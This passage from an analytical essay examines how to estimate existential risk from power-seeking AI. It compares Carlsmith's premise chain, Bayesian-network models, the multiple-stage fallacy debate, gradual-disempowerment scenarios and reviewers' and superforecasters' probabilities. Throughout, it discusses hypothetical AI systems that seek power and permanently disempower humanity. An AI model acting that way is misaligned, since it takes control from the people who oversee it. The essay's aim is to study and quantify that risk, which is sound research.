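*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) tries to map the whole argument in this way, building on a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the main disagreements about AI risk. The project used Analytica, a decision-modeling program. An arrow in the model means that information about one node should affect the estimate for another, whether or not the first causes the second. The model can therefore include dependence between beliefs. For example, a group of nodes on what people infer about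 intelligence from human evolution feeds into questions about both when advanced AI will arrive and how fast it will then improve.

The map also shows a connection between links B and D that is only implicit in a simple chain, as part of a conditional probability. Whether advanced AI is an agent affects whether it will try to modify itself or design successors. This in turn affects how fast its abilities grow, and so how hard it is to control. According to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, the project's software demonstration includes Carlsmith's premises as an "inside view", alongside more general "outside view" estimates. The team worked mostly on the map at first and planned to get numbers from experts later.

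The forum post *ai x risk integrating on the shoulders of giants* combines a Bayesian network with repeated simulations. It estimates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 1.68% by 2070, or 5.32% if people have built artificial general intelligence by then. Together, these figures imply about a 32% probability that people build it by 2070. Carlsmith's total is 5.1%, or 7.9% if APS systems are certain to be feasible. The forecast of AI progress therefore seems to explain more of the gap between 1.68% and 5.1% than the estimates of what happens afterwards, although the two sources define advanced AI differently.

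The post's case for networks is partly mistaken. The chain rule holds however many causes a claim has, so the post is wrong that multiplying conditional probabilities assumes a single path of cause and effect. In one example, building advanced AI has a 30% chance of being feasible and an 80% chance of happening if it is, which gives 24%. The post then adds incentives as another cause and gets about 17%. The total fell because the new figures imply a 56% chance, rather than 80%, that people would build advanced AI if it were feasible. Adding incentives may have helped by prompting a better estimate, but it didn't reveal an error in the multiplication.

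The post also warns that shared causes lead to overconfidence, citing a story in which Abraham Lincoln gave little weight to two reports that came from the same source. This is sound advice about evidence for a single claim, since a report that repeats another adds nothing. But in a chain of required events, if a shared cause makes all the links more likely together, ignoring it makes the estimated total probability too low.

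Recent quantitative models apply networks to narrower risks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the losses from attackers who use AI, including in a ransomware scenario. A more capable AI system helps with many steps of an attack, so the model conditions the steps on scores from cybersecurity benchmarks such as Cybench. These scores account for some of the correlation between steps, as the world-type does in a mixture. Researchers can measure them, whereas nobody can yet measure the competence of future institutions.

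*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks for deciding how much cyber risk is acceptable. The paper notes that researchers can enter a range of plausible values instead of a single score, and can model a catastrophe that has never happened by setting out the conditions that would lead to it. Bayesian networks can therefore be used to model permanent disempowerment as well. But without historical data, the conditional probabilities have to come from expert judgement, and experts who share a mistaken view will put the same mistake into many nodes.

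These cybersecurity models are about people misusing AI, so they provide evidence about how to model dependence but little about whether AI systems will seek power themselves. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) prioritizes finding ways to model correlated failures across multiple AI systems, because current methods often examine one system at a time. Carlsmith and Aschenbrenner's dispute about whether many systems would fail together depends on this kind of correlation.

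The drawback of a network is the number of estimates it needs. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists computation and the choice of probabilities as obstacles to using large networks. A yes-or-no claim with five yes-or-no parents needs 32 conditional probabilities, one for each combination of the parents' values. For a cyberattack, experts can compare some of these with real incidents. For link D, most of them would describe combinations of events that nobody has seen, such as a fast takeoff with competent governments and badly aligned agents. A mixture of two or three world-types is cruder, but it needs so few numbers that a forecaster can think about each one.

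## Two objections to multiplying: too many stages and missing routes

Carlsmith's credences are already conditional, but critics still think his method gives too low a figure. Some say that people who split an event into stages tend to underestimate its probability, even when they know the chain rule. Others point out that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without every stage in his argument happening.

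### Trump's nomination and cryonics

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. His article, "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", listed six things Trump had to do and gave each a probability of 50%, which multiplies to 1.6% for all six. By the following March, Trump had done the first four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would do the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

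Yudkowsky considers this an example of the "Multiple-Stage Fallacy". He argues that splitting an event into many stages and multiplying their probabilities gives too low a result, because people don't fully assume that the earlier stages have happened when judging later ones, overlook other ways of reaching the outcome, and give each stage a middling probability. Carlsmith later listed much the same three biases in his report. Yudkowsky's other example is an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman, who multiplied about 30 probabilities to get the chance that cryonics will work. Cryonics means freezing people when they die, in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman answered each charge in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

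On conditioning, Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably pictured the Trump of 2015 trying to collect delegates in the spring of 2016, when he should have pictured a Trump who had been winning for months. If Silver had given the last two stages a joint probability of 74% and kept 50% for each of the others, his total would have been 4.6%. With conditional probabilities of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 80% for the six stages, it would have been 12%. Both totals are still low, and Yudkowsky accepts that a low estimate might have been reasonable in 2015. The market's 74% also reflected news that nobody had in 2015, such as how Trump's rivals were doing.

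Kaufman replied that his figures were conditional, as he had explained in a footnote. His probability that the cryonics company would go out of business, for instance, assumed that society hadn't collapsed. But he agreed that it is very hard to imagine a series of surprises as vividly as if they had happened, and he takes such predictions less seriously for that reason. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave the example that Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance that getting frozen and staying frozen would go well. If it did go well, the reason would probably be something like cryonics having become big and successful, which would also improve the chances of revival. Nobody could search for explanations like this before filling in each of 30 numbers.

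Yudkowsky doesn't think Silver missed any important routes to the outcome. Kaufman deliberately left some out because he saw only one likely route to revival, in which people scan the frozen brain and simulate it on a computer. He put the chance of physical revival at under 0.1%, because the chemicals that protect the tissue from freezing are so toxic. Leaving out a route that unlikely can't distort the total much unless the total is also tiny.

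As for middling probabilities, a 74% chance of passing Silver's last two stages means something like 90% for one and 80% for the other. Yudkowsky points out that anyone who gave such figures without a market to support them would sound overconfident. But caution about each stage produces an extreme answer about the whole:

| Number of stages | 50% for each | 80% for each | 95% for each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
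| 1 | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 51% | 86% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 26% | 74% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% | 60% |

If a forecaster gives each of *n* stages 50%, the overall probability is 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the event. Forecasters can test themselves by splitting a stage they rated at 50%. With two equally likely steps, each should have a conditional probability of about 71%. With four, each should have about 84%. Forecasters who still give every step 50% are letting the number of steps determine their estimate.

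Kaufman had made a related mistake in his first version, which had so many categories for unspecified problems that these alone gave a 75% chance of failure. He later corrected this. He rejected the suggestion that he had listed stages to reach a sceptical answer. He wanted cryonics to work, and had decided beforehand what probability would make him sign up.

The chain rule still holds, so a total can be too low only if some of the conditional probabilities are too low or the stages weren't all necessary. Several commenters on Yudkowsky's post disliked the word "fallacy" because it lets critics dismiss an estimate for having many stages without finding a mistake in it. One passed on a recollection from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, that the top forecasters used the method all the time. Kaufman adds that businesses use it to predict how many potential customers will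 complete every step to a purchase, and that it works much better than guessing the final figure. But those businesses can measure what fraction of people go on from each step to the next, and nobody has such data for power-seeking AI.

### Soares's numbers for Carlsmith's premises

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares applies the objection to Carlsmith. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about every step will tend towards 1.6% with six premises and 12.5% with three. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of the two, and Soares worries that the estimate comes mostly from the argument's multi-step format.

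That coincidence is weak evidence. If a tendency to pick probabilities near 50% explained both of Carlsmith's versions, the shorter version's total should have been eight times as high. The totals were almost equal, but this doesn't rule out such a tendency, because he tried to keep the versions consistent.

Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95% for the three-premise version, which multiply to 77%. He guessed that the longer version would give him a lower answer, then tried it. His six numbers were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. The table groups the numbers by question.

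| Question | Three premises | Six premises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will APS systems be feasible by 2070? | 85% | 85% |
| Will there be strong incentives, and will practical alignment be much harder? | 95% | 100% × 90% = 90% |
| Will misaligned systems disempower humanity catastrophically? | 95% | 95% × 95% × 100% = 90% |
| Total | 77% | 69% |

The three-premise version doesn't mention incentives, but Soares was certain of them, so for him the middle row's question was the same in both versions. The next row's questions are nearly the same too, because AI systems could hardly disempower humanity without causing a trillion dollars of damage. So he should have given almost the same answers, yet both were about five points lower in the version with more premises. The effect is therefore real, even in someone who was watching for it. He thinks both totals are too low.

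It is also much too small to explain why Soares and Carlsmith disagree. In the three-premise version, Soares gives about 90% to the last two premises together, and Carlsmith gives them 7%. Carlsmith explains the gap by saying he puts more weight than Soares on optimistic possibilities about many things, including how easy alignment is, how fast AI progresses and how well institutions respond. Soares is above 90% on most of the premises, while Carlsmith has significant doubts about several, which together make his overall probability much lower.

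Carlsmith replies that some events do require many separate things to happen, as in his lottery, lightning and shark prediction, and that estimating their probability in one step would be a mistake. He thinks a good argument is divided "at the joints", so that each premise covers a doubt people can hold separately from the others. For AI, he considers three premises close to the minimum: advanced AI arrives by 2070, alignment is difficult, and people fail to deal with that difficulty. Reasonable people can be unsure about each for largely unrelated reasons. By that standard, six premises are too many only if some repeat the same doubt.

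### Writing survival as a conjunction

Carlsmith's positively worded versions of the premises don't satisfy Soares, because they list developments that would each prevent the catastrophe by themselves. If an estimator gives each one a probability near 50%, the probability of survival comes out near 63/64 with six premises, or 7/8 with three. Either outcome will look unlikely if it is written as a list of things that must all happen. Soares therefore wants estimators to write survival as such a list too, and then reconcile the results.

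In his example, which uses made-up probabilities, humanity survives until 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), alignment is fairly easy (75%), and researchers take alignment seriously and are competent at it (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Adding Carlsmith's 5% for catastrophe gives 27.5%, which leaves nearly three-quarters of the probability unaccounted for.

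Carlsmith found the exercise helpful, but doubted that humanity needs all three things. People might survive with less time, or the problem might be easy enough for mediocre researchers to solve. The chance of surviving without all three matters more than the three probabilities. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving if it gets all three. Its overall chance is then 24% if it has a 5% chance of surviving without them all, and 59% if that chance is 50%.

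A year after Carlsmith's report came out, Soares published a much longer list in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022). He puts the probability of catastrophe within our lifetimes above 90%. In a disjunctive model, as *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains, any one of several conditions is enough for disaster, so the total is at least as high as the probability of the most likely one. Soares thinks failure at almost any point would be enough:

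- The world has to allow a way of using AI that prevents other AI systems from destroying it. A leading organisation has to know this, accept it and have time to carry it out, and governments must not get in the way.
- Researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have an advanced system to study.
- The organisation that gets there first has to distinguish real alignment solutions from fake ones under great pressure, without splitting up or leaking its technology.

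He anticipates the objection that he makes the multiple-stage mistake in reverse by multiplying chances of success that are obviously correlated. He agrees that they are, mainly because they all depend on how competent humanity is. If there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent enough to meet every requirement, survival can't be less likely than 10%, however many requirements he lists. His estimate therefore rests on his low opinion of humanity's competence, and he says that a rapid improvement in that competence would defeat his whole argument. He also concedes that some requirements can substitute for others, since a good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run organisation.

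One commenter noticed that Soares takes it for granted that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. This assumption makes up most of link D, but it isn't on the list. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is poor compared with what is possible. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, took about 72 hours to surpass what people had worked out in 2,500 years. But that is evidence about capability at Go, which is a separate question from whether a capable system would win against organised opposition. Someone who put the chance of it winning at 50% would roughly halve their estimate of the risk.

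The forecaster Eli Lifland, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, also thinks its structure makes the risk look too low. He suggests asking how humanity could reach a "win condition", a term strategy board game players use for a position from which they can be fairly confident of winning. Here it would mean a position in which nobody will go on to deploy AI that disempowers people. For example, the leading developers might agree to slow down while safer AI systems help them detect dangerous ones. Imagining a particular AI system trying to take over makes it easy to forget how many developers there may be. Humanity also has to stay safe year after year. If each year brings a 2% chance that someone deploys a system that takes over, humanity has a 55% chance of avoiding a takeover for 30 years and a 13% chance of avoiding one for a century.

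Carlsmith agreed that such a position is important and that his report could have said more about it. But he thought estimating the chance of a really good future would bring in too many other questions, such as whether people would misuse aligned AI. Lifland's narrower version avoids most of these questions, because a position can be safe from AI takeover without being good in other ways.

### Errors in the other direction

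Disjunctive arguments can make a risk look too high. Suppose there are ten independent routes to disaster, each with a probability of 2%. The chance that at least one leads to disaster is 18%. Someone who gives each route 10% because it sounds plausible will get 65%, or 100% if they add the probabilities, which is correct only when no two routes can both occur. In practice, people seldom do the calculation, and instead say that the case for danger is disjunctive and rely on the length of the list to persuade.

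Psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate the chance that several events will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will. In 1973, Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between bets on drawing red marbles from a bag. Most chose to bet on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red (a 48% chance) rather than on drawing red once from a bag that was half red (50%). Most also preferred the 50% bet to one on drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red (52%). The usual explanation is that people start from the probability of a single draw and don't adjust it enough.

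This suggests that people who estimate the probability of a long chain of events in one step will tend to overestimate it, and that multiplying the probabilities of the stages would correct the error. It also suggests that people underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. They may therefore underestimate the chance that at least one safeguard will work, or that at least one route will lead to disaster.

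Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed in 1994 that describing an event in more detail, which psychologists call "unpacking" it, makes it seem more likely. They asked people how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States was from natural causes. The average answer was 58%. When people instead judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%.

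Unpacking raises the estimated probability of whichever outcome someone describes in detail. Listing ways for AI to take over will make takeover seem more likely, and listing ways for the chain to break will make it seem less likely. Yudkowsky accused Kaufman, whose model listed the many things that could go wrong with cryonics, of making success seem less likely in this way. Carlsmith's premises can also make takeover seem less likely, since each one prompts the reader to think of reasons it might be false.

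Bar-Hillel's experiment used marble draws with known probabilities, and the other experiment concerned causes of death, for which statistics exist. Neither involved conditional estimates about unprecedented events, so the results suggest the direction of a bias but not its size. Comparing many forecasters' probability estimates for the same premises would be a more direct test.

### Power-seeking catastrophes outside the chain

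Even perfect conditional probabilities cover only the chain itself. The complete sum is:

total AI risk = P(chain) + P(existential catastrophe from AI without the complete chain)

Nothing counts twice, because the last term covers only catastrophes in which at least one premise is false.

Carlsmith added a percentage point or two to his 5% for power-seeking exceptions. In his exchange with Soares, he mentioned another exception, in which alignment is easy but people get it wrong anyway. Soares said he was thinking mostly of accidental deployment, and also of strange and surprising ways some clause of a premise might turn out false.

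Carlsmith doubts that such exceptions make up more than half of the risk from power-seeking AI. He argues that almost any story in which AI ends humanity's prospects includes a trillion dollars of damage and complete disempowerment. The first premise requires little more than instrumental convergence does, and the main stories all involve strong incentives and a hard alignment problem. His adjustment of one or two percentage points is consistent with this, since it would be between a sixth and two-sevenths of his adjusted total.

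This reasoning is convincing for the later premises, which describe the catastrophe itself. It is weaker for premise 3, which can be false because aligned and misaligned systems are about equally hard to build. Careful developers would then build safe systems, but careless ones might not. With enough developers, such exceptions could make up a larger share of the risk than Carlsmith's adjustment suggests.

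The adjustment leaves out catastrophes that don't centre on AI systems seeking power. Lifland's estimates give a rough idea of how likely these might be. He put the probability that all six of Carlsmith's premises are true at 30%, and the probability of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%, so between a seventh and a quarter of his total risk came from routes the premises don't cover.

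### Losing control without power-seeking

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence "without any coordinated power-seeking". Economies, cultures and governments currently serve people fairly well, partly because people vote, choose what to buy and go on strike. Less obviously, these systems also serve people because they can't function without human work and thought. Someone can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and the customer has money because their own work is useful to somebody else. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending.

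If AI does most of the work, the money paid for that work stops going to workers. Companies that insist on human decisions fall behind those that don't. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. People might try to use politics to protect their economic position, but companies that profit from automation would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

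Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people remain rich but have less and less say over what the economy is for. In the more extreme one, AI outcompetes people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities.

This route needs capable AI systems, some of which can make decisions, but every system could do what its owner wants. People hand over power in small amounts for good commercial reasons, so nobody has to lose a struggle for it. The result could still be as permanent as in link D.

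Kulveit and colleagues present their case as six claims, and multiplying six middling probabilities for them would be a mistake. Some describe the present, for instance that society's systems broadly serve people and that this depends partly on human labour, and a reader could give these probabilities close to 100%. Others describe things that would make the problem worse, such as AI following harmful incentives more effectively than humans do, but disempowerment might happen without them. Two important claims are conditional: if these systems rely less on people, people will have less control over them, and if the systems then drift far enough from human interests, people will end up disempowered. Someone who expects people to keep enough of the work, or to stop the process in time, can therefore accept all six claims and still think disempowerment unlikely.

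*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that these scenarios assume uninterrupted AI progress while human power declines. This assumption needs its own argument, because advanced chips depend on stable governments, international trade and enormous investment, and a society that stopped working well for people might also stop producing better AI. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the economy in their scenario keeps growing by the usual measures. This is plausible for mild disempowerment, but less so if disempowerment also brings political disorder.

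*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a "decisive" AI takeover with an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which AI creates many smaller problems that gradually weaken economies and political institutions. Eventually a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. AI systems might have no power at the end, so this route skips link D as well as link C. It counts toward the total for existential catastrophe but not the total for disempowerment by AI.

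Sienicki and Sienicki divide existential risk from AI differently, by whether a civilization-scale catastrophe occurs:

P(existential outcome) = P(existential outcome with catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without catastrophe)

They warn that nobody may drop the last term without assuming that its probability is zero. Their division cuts across Carlsmith's, as these examples show:

| | With a civilization-scale catastrophe | Without one |
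| --- | --- | --- |
| AI systems seek power | Systems attack and defeat human institutions | Systems gain control peacefully, through business and persuasion |
| They don't | Accumulated damage ends in collapse | People hand over decisions until they can't take them back |

Carlsmith's chain covers most of the top row. It leaves out a takeover that does less than a trillion dollars of damage, although he thinks a takeover is very unlikely to do so little. Adding his estimate to a separate estimate for catastrophes would count the top left cell twice and could miss the bottom right cell.

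Another way to avoid missing routes is to use premises broad enough to include them. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) uses only two: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. It then classifies "survival stories", in which humanity survives into the far future. In any such story, one of the premises must be false. For example, a ban on AI research could keep the systems from becoming powerful, or powerful systems might have goals that lead them to leave people alone.

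A drawback of this breadth is that the second premise combines agency, power-seeking and irreversible power in one judgement. The survival stories are also alternatives to one another, so Soares's objection to Carlsmith's positive versions applies to them. Someone who thought of ten survival stories and gave each a modest chance could become nearly certain of survival, even if the same failure of government or science would rule out most of them.

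How much the missing routes matter depends on how likely a person thinks the chain is. In Carlsmith's or Lifland's estimates, power-seeking still accounts for most of the total risk after the missing routes are added. Someone who doubts that AI systems will seek power might give the chain a probability of 0.5% and gradual disempowerment 3%, so most of the risk they see would come from outside the chain.

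The two parts can also move in opposite directions. Suppose another person gives 5% to the chain and 3% to gradual disempowerment, and then learns that developers have found a reliable way to prevent unintended power-seeking. The 5% should fall almost to zero, but the 3% won't fall with it, since Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning each system with its designers' intentions is not enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. The 3% might even rise, because people would have less reason to hesitate before letting such systems run more of the world.

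## What reviewers' and forecasters' numbers show about correlation

Twelve people reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave their own probabilities. Soares used the version with three premises, and the other eleven used the version with six. For each of those eleven, the table lists the product of their figures and the overall probability they stated.

| Reviewer | 1. APS feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment much harder | 4. Over $1 trillion damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
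| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 43.5% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30.0% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11.4% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
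| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | none | 2% |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99% | 50% | none | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | none | below 0.001% |

Among reviewers who gave exact figures, estimates for disempowerment have the widest range in percentage points, from Thorstad's 0.5% to Kokotajlo's 95%. This difference alone would make their totals differ by a factor of 190. Much of that factor comes from Thorstad's estimate, since the next-lowest exact figure is 20%. His 0.1% for premise 3 lowers his total even more than his disempowerment estimate does.

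The figures for each premise also show where people disagree, even when their totals match. Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer both put the overall risk at 2%. Wallace doubts that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, and if he learned that they were, his figures would imply a risk of about 20%. The anonymous reviewer already expects them to be feasible, so the same news would hardly change that reviewer's estimate. Aschenbrenner gives the same figures as Carlsmith for premises 2, 3 and 4 but lower figures for the other three, which makes his total a tenth of Carlsmith's. The largest reduction comes from his forecast of AI progress, although his distinctive arguments are about correction.

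Only Kokotajlo's stated total is far from the product of his separate figures. The overall question did not require reviewers to multiply, so the extra 21 percentage points could come from routes outside the chain, in which case his estimate for the chain could be right but would not cover all the risk. They could also mean that he thinks his own conditional probabilities are too low, since his review raises the multiple-stage objection. If he kept 77% for premise 1 and wanted the chain alone to reach 65%, the other five figures would have to average about 97%, compared with 89% now.

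### Averaging before or after multiplying

Nine of these reviewers gave a usable figure for all six premises. Multiplying each reviewer's six figures together and then averaging the nine products gives 11.2%. Averaging the nine answers to each premise first gives 61.9%, 67.2%, 52.2%, 57.6%, 53.3% and 83.8%, which multiply to 5.6%.

The gap comes from correlation across reviewers. Those who gave a high figure to one premise tended to give high figures to others, so a few reviewers' figures multiply to a large product. Averaging each premise separately loses these combinations. The arithmetic is the same as for a mixture of dangerous and safe worlds, with reviewers in place of worlds.

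Each reviewer's figures are already conditional, so if they are accurate, multiplying them gives the right result for that reviewer. It would be a mistake, though, to average the reviewers' figures for each premise, multiply those averages, and treat the product as the reviewers' average opinion.

Most of the correlation involves the later premises. Multiplying each reviewer's probabilities for the first two premises and then averaging the results gives 39.7%, slightly less than the 41.6% from multiplying the average probabilities, so reviewers who expected APS systems to be feasible were not generally more confident about incentives. For the last four premises, the same two methods give 20.3% and 13.4%. The rest of the overall gap between the methods arises because reviewers who were confident of the first two premises together also tended to give higher probabilities to the last four.

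Kokotajlo and Lifland account for 73% of the sum of the nine products. Without them, the average of the products is 3.9% and the product of the averages is 2.8%. The average of the products is still higher, but the size of the gap depends heavily on these two people, who were not chosen at random.

### If the first two premises hold

Dividing each reviewer's product by their probability for the first two premises gives the risk that remains if APS systems become feasible and there are strong incentives to build them. This risk ranges from almost zero for Thorstad to 63% for Kokotajlo, with an unweighted average of about 20%.

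But some reviewers thought the first two premises were much more likely than others did. Kokotajlo gave them a joint probability of 69%, and Thorstad gave them 15%. Suppose we treat the reviewers' estimates as rival hypotheses and give them equal weight at the start. If both premises turn out to be true, Bayes' rule makes each reviewer's new weight proportional to the joint probability that reviewer gave.

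Kokotajlo's weight rises from 11% to 19%, Lifland's rises from 11% to 16%, and Thorstad's falls from 11% to 4%. With these weights, the average remaining risk is 28%. This is consistent with the original average, since 39.7% × 28.2% = 11.2%. The equally weighted average of 20% doesn't match because it doesn't account for how well each reviewer predicted what happened.

The 28% illustrates reweighting and is not an estimate of the risk. It rests on the assumptions that exactly one of nine reviewers has the right probabilities and that each was equally likely to be that person. The calculation also keeps their later figures fixed, although if APS systems arrived early, there would be more time before 2070 for things to go wrong.

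Whether to reweight at all depends on why the reviewers disagree. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a forum post about this kind of estimate, compares this to trading shares. A trader who loses money on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday should hesitate to bet against the market's price for Boeing on Thursday, even if the reasons for each trade were unrelated. The losses are evidence that market prices are more accurate than the trader's own estimates. Similarly, a sceptic who turns out to be wrong about the first premises should put more trust in people who were right, even if the sceptic doesn't understand their reasons.

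As with rival schools of thought, that advice is sound only if a person's answers to all the premises come from the same reasoning, and not just from a gloomy or cheerful temperament. The first anonymous reviewer's answers also show that people who predict APS systems don't necessarily predict disaster.

### The correlation matrix

*Multiple stages of fallacy* calculates the correlation between reviewers' answers for each pair of premises. It first converts each probability *p* to log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), so that differences near 0% and 100% don't look artificially small. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes about 2.2 and 99% becomes about 4.6. The six premises form 15 pairs, and 13 of the correlations were positive. If each sign were an independent coin toss, 13 or more would be positive only 0.4% of the time.

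The post's author immediately says that readers should trust this calculation "almost not at all". The 15 correlations share the same reviewers and premises, so they are not independent. The calculation gives a small probability of seeing the result if only chance were at work, which is different from the probability that chance produced it. The author also asks whether the post would have included the calculation if it had come out the other way.

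The treatment of Soares is another problem. He gave only three figures, so the author split his 95% for incentives and alignment into two equal factors and his 95% for the rest into three. This puts him at 97% or 98% on five premises in a row. One person near the top on every premise raises the correlations, and the even split behind these figures is partly the author's invention.

Repeating the calculation with only the nine reviewers who gave complete answers yields ten positive correlations out of 15. Fifteen coin tosses would give at least ten heads about 15% of the time. So the claim that all the estimates tend to rise and fall together looks weak in this group.

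The estimates for alignment difficulty and disempowerment stand out, with a correlation of 0.93 across the nine reviewers and 0.79 without Thorstad. The post suggests that someone who expects sudden jumps in capability will think both that alignment methods may stop working as systems improve and that a system could overtake society's defences before anyone reacts. Such a jump would be a common cause of both failures, so the correlation would reflect more than general optimism or pessimism. But a sample of eight or nine reviewers is too small to show whether they had this reason in mind.

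The post also argues that estimators usually understate this kind of dependence when they supply conditional probabilities. The matrix can't show whether this is true, because a positive correlation across reviewers could appear even if they had all conditioned perfectly but disagreed about the world, and could also appear if none of them had conditioned perfectly.

### Mixing answers from different people

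In 2022, a health economist who posts as Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's steps that assumed AI had been invented and dropped the 2070 deadline. Froolow then built synthetic forecasts by picking a respondent at random for each step and multiplying the resulting estimates. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method to study the chance that other civilisations exist.

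Across 5,000 synthetic forecasts, the simple average risk was about 9.6%, but slightly more than half the forecasts were below 3%. This happens because a single figure of 1% brings the whole product to 1% or less, and a figure of 100% can't offset it, since multiplying by 100% changes nothing. If people mostly give middling answers but occasionally give a very low one, many of the products will be very low. Froolow concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and that research should concentrate on finding out whether we do.

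The random mixing assumes that a person's answer to one question is unrelated to their answers to the others. In a commenter's example of how this can go wrong, Aida gives 10% to each of six stages and Bjorn gives 99%, so Aida's overall estimate is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%. If each of them is equally likely to be right, the average risk is 47%. Mixing their answers stage by stage gives an average of 2.6%, and most of the synthetic forecasts combine Aida's answers on some stages with Bjorn's on others, which is a set of views neither of them holds.

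The nine reviewers' figures show the effect on a smaller scale. One reviewer, Thorstad, gave figures close to zero for alignment difficulty and disempowerment. If a program drew the figure for each premise from a random reviewer, 21% of the synthetic forecasts would contain at least one of those two figures. Mixing would therefore raise the share of forecasts with almost no risk from 11% to 21%, even though no reviewer had become more optimistic. The synthetic forecasts would average 5.6%, the same result as multiplying the reviewers' average figures for each premise.

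Froolow recognised that the method was very sensitive to correlation and examined the survey answers for it. There was more than chance would produce, mostly involving the question about alignment, but Froolow thought the conclusion would survive. Another commenter suggested a better check, which was to multiply each respondent's own answers and compare the results. Froolow did so:

| | Answers mixed between people | Each person's answers kept together |
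| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple average | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |

Some of the difference arises because the two methods handle missing answers differently. Even so, the simple average nearly doubled, much as it does for Carlsmith's reviewers. The geometric mean of the odds (which multiplies the odds from all n forecasts, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability) changed less. Froolow reasonably replied that this was not a large error compared with uncertainty of a factor of ten, but it does matter to anyone who wants to use the average.

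The choice of average also matters. Froolow's headline figure, 1.6%, is a geometric mean of odds. Suppose you win a bet only if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second is equally likely to be one that lands heads 98% of the time or one that does so 2% of the time. Your chance of winning is either 49% or 1%, so overall it is 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. That method can be a good way to pool forecasts from people who have seen different evidence, but Froolow interpreted the spread as covering different possible worlds, and it is the wrong way to average over those.

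The skewed distribution is real. The low headline figure depends on the choice to mix answers across people, which removes the correlation between each person's answers, and then to take the geometric mean, which gives the lowest totals great influence.

### The superforecasters' six answers

Good Judgment collected a larger set of answers. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's premises separately. Others then joined them to discuss the questions as a team, and everyone could revise their forecasts until May 2023. The table gives the median forecasts at each stage, alongside Carlsmith's 2021 figures.

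| Premise | Individuals, 2022 | Group, May 2023 | Carlsmith, 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. APS systems feasible | 67.5% | 80% | 65% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 85% | 90% | 80% |
| 3. Practical alignment much harder | 50% | 58% | 40% |
| 4. Power-seeking costs over $1 trillion | 30% | 25% | 65% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 13.5% | 5% | 40% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% | 95% |
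| Product of the figures above | 0.9% | 0.2% | 5.1% |
| Overall answer | 0.3% | 1% | 5% |

In May 2023, the group's overall answer was about five times the product of its medians, but eight months earlier it was only a third of the product. The multiple-stage bias, in which people give a higher figure when they judge the whole outcome directly, could explain the May result but not the earlier one.

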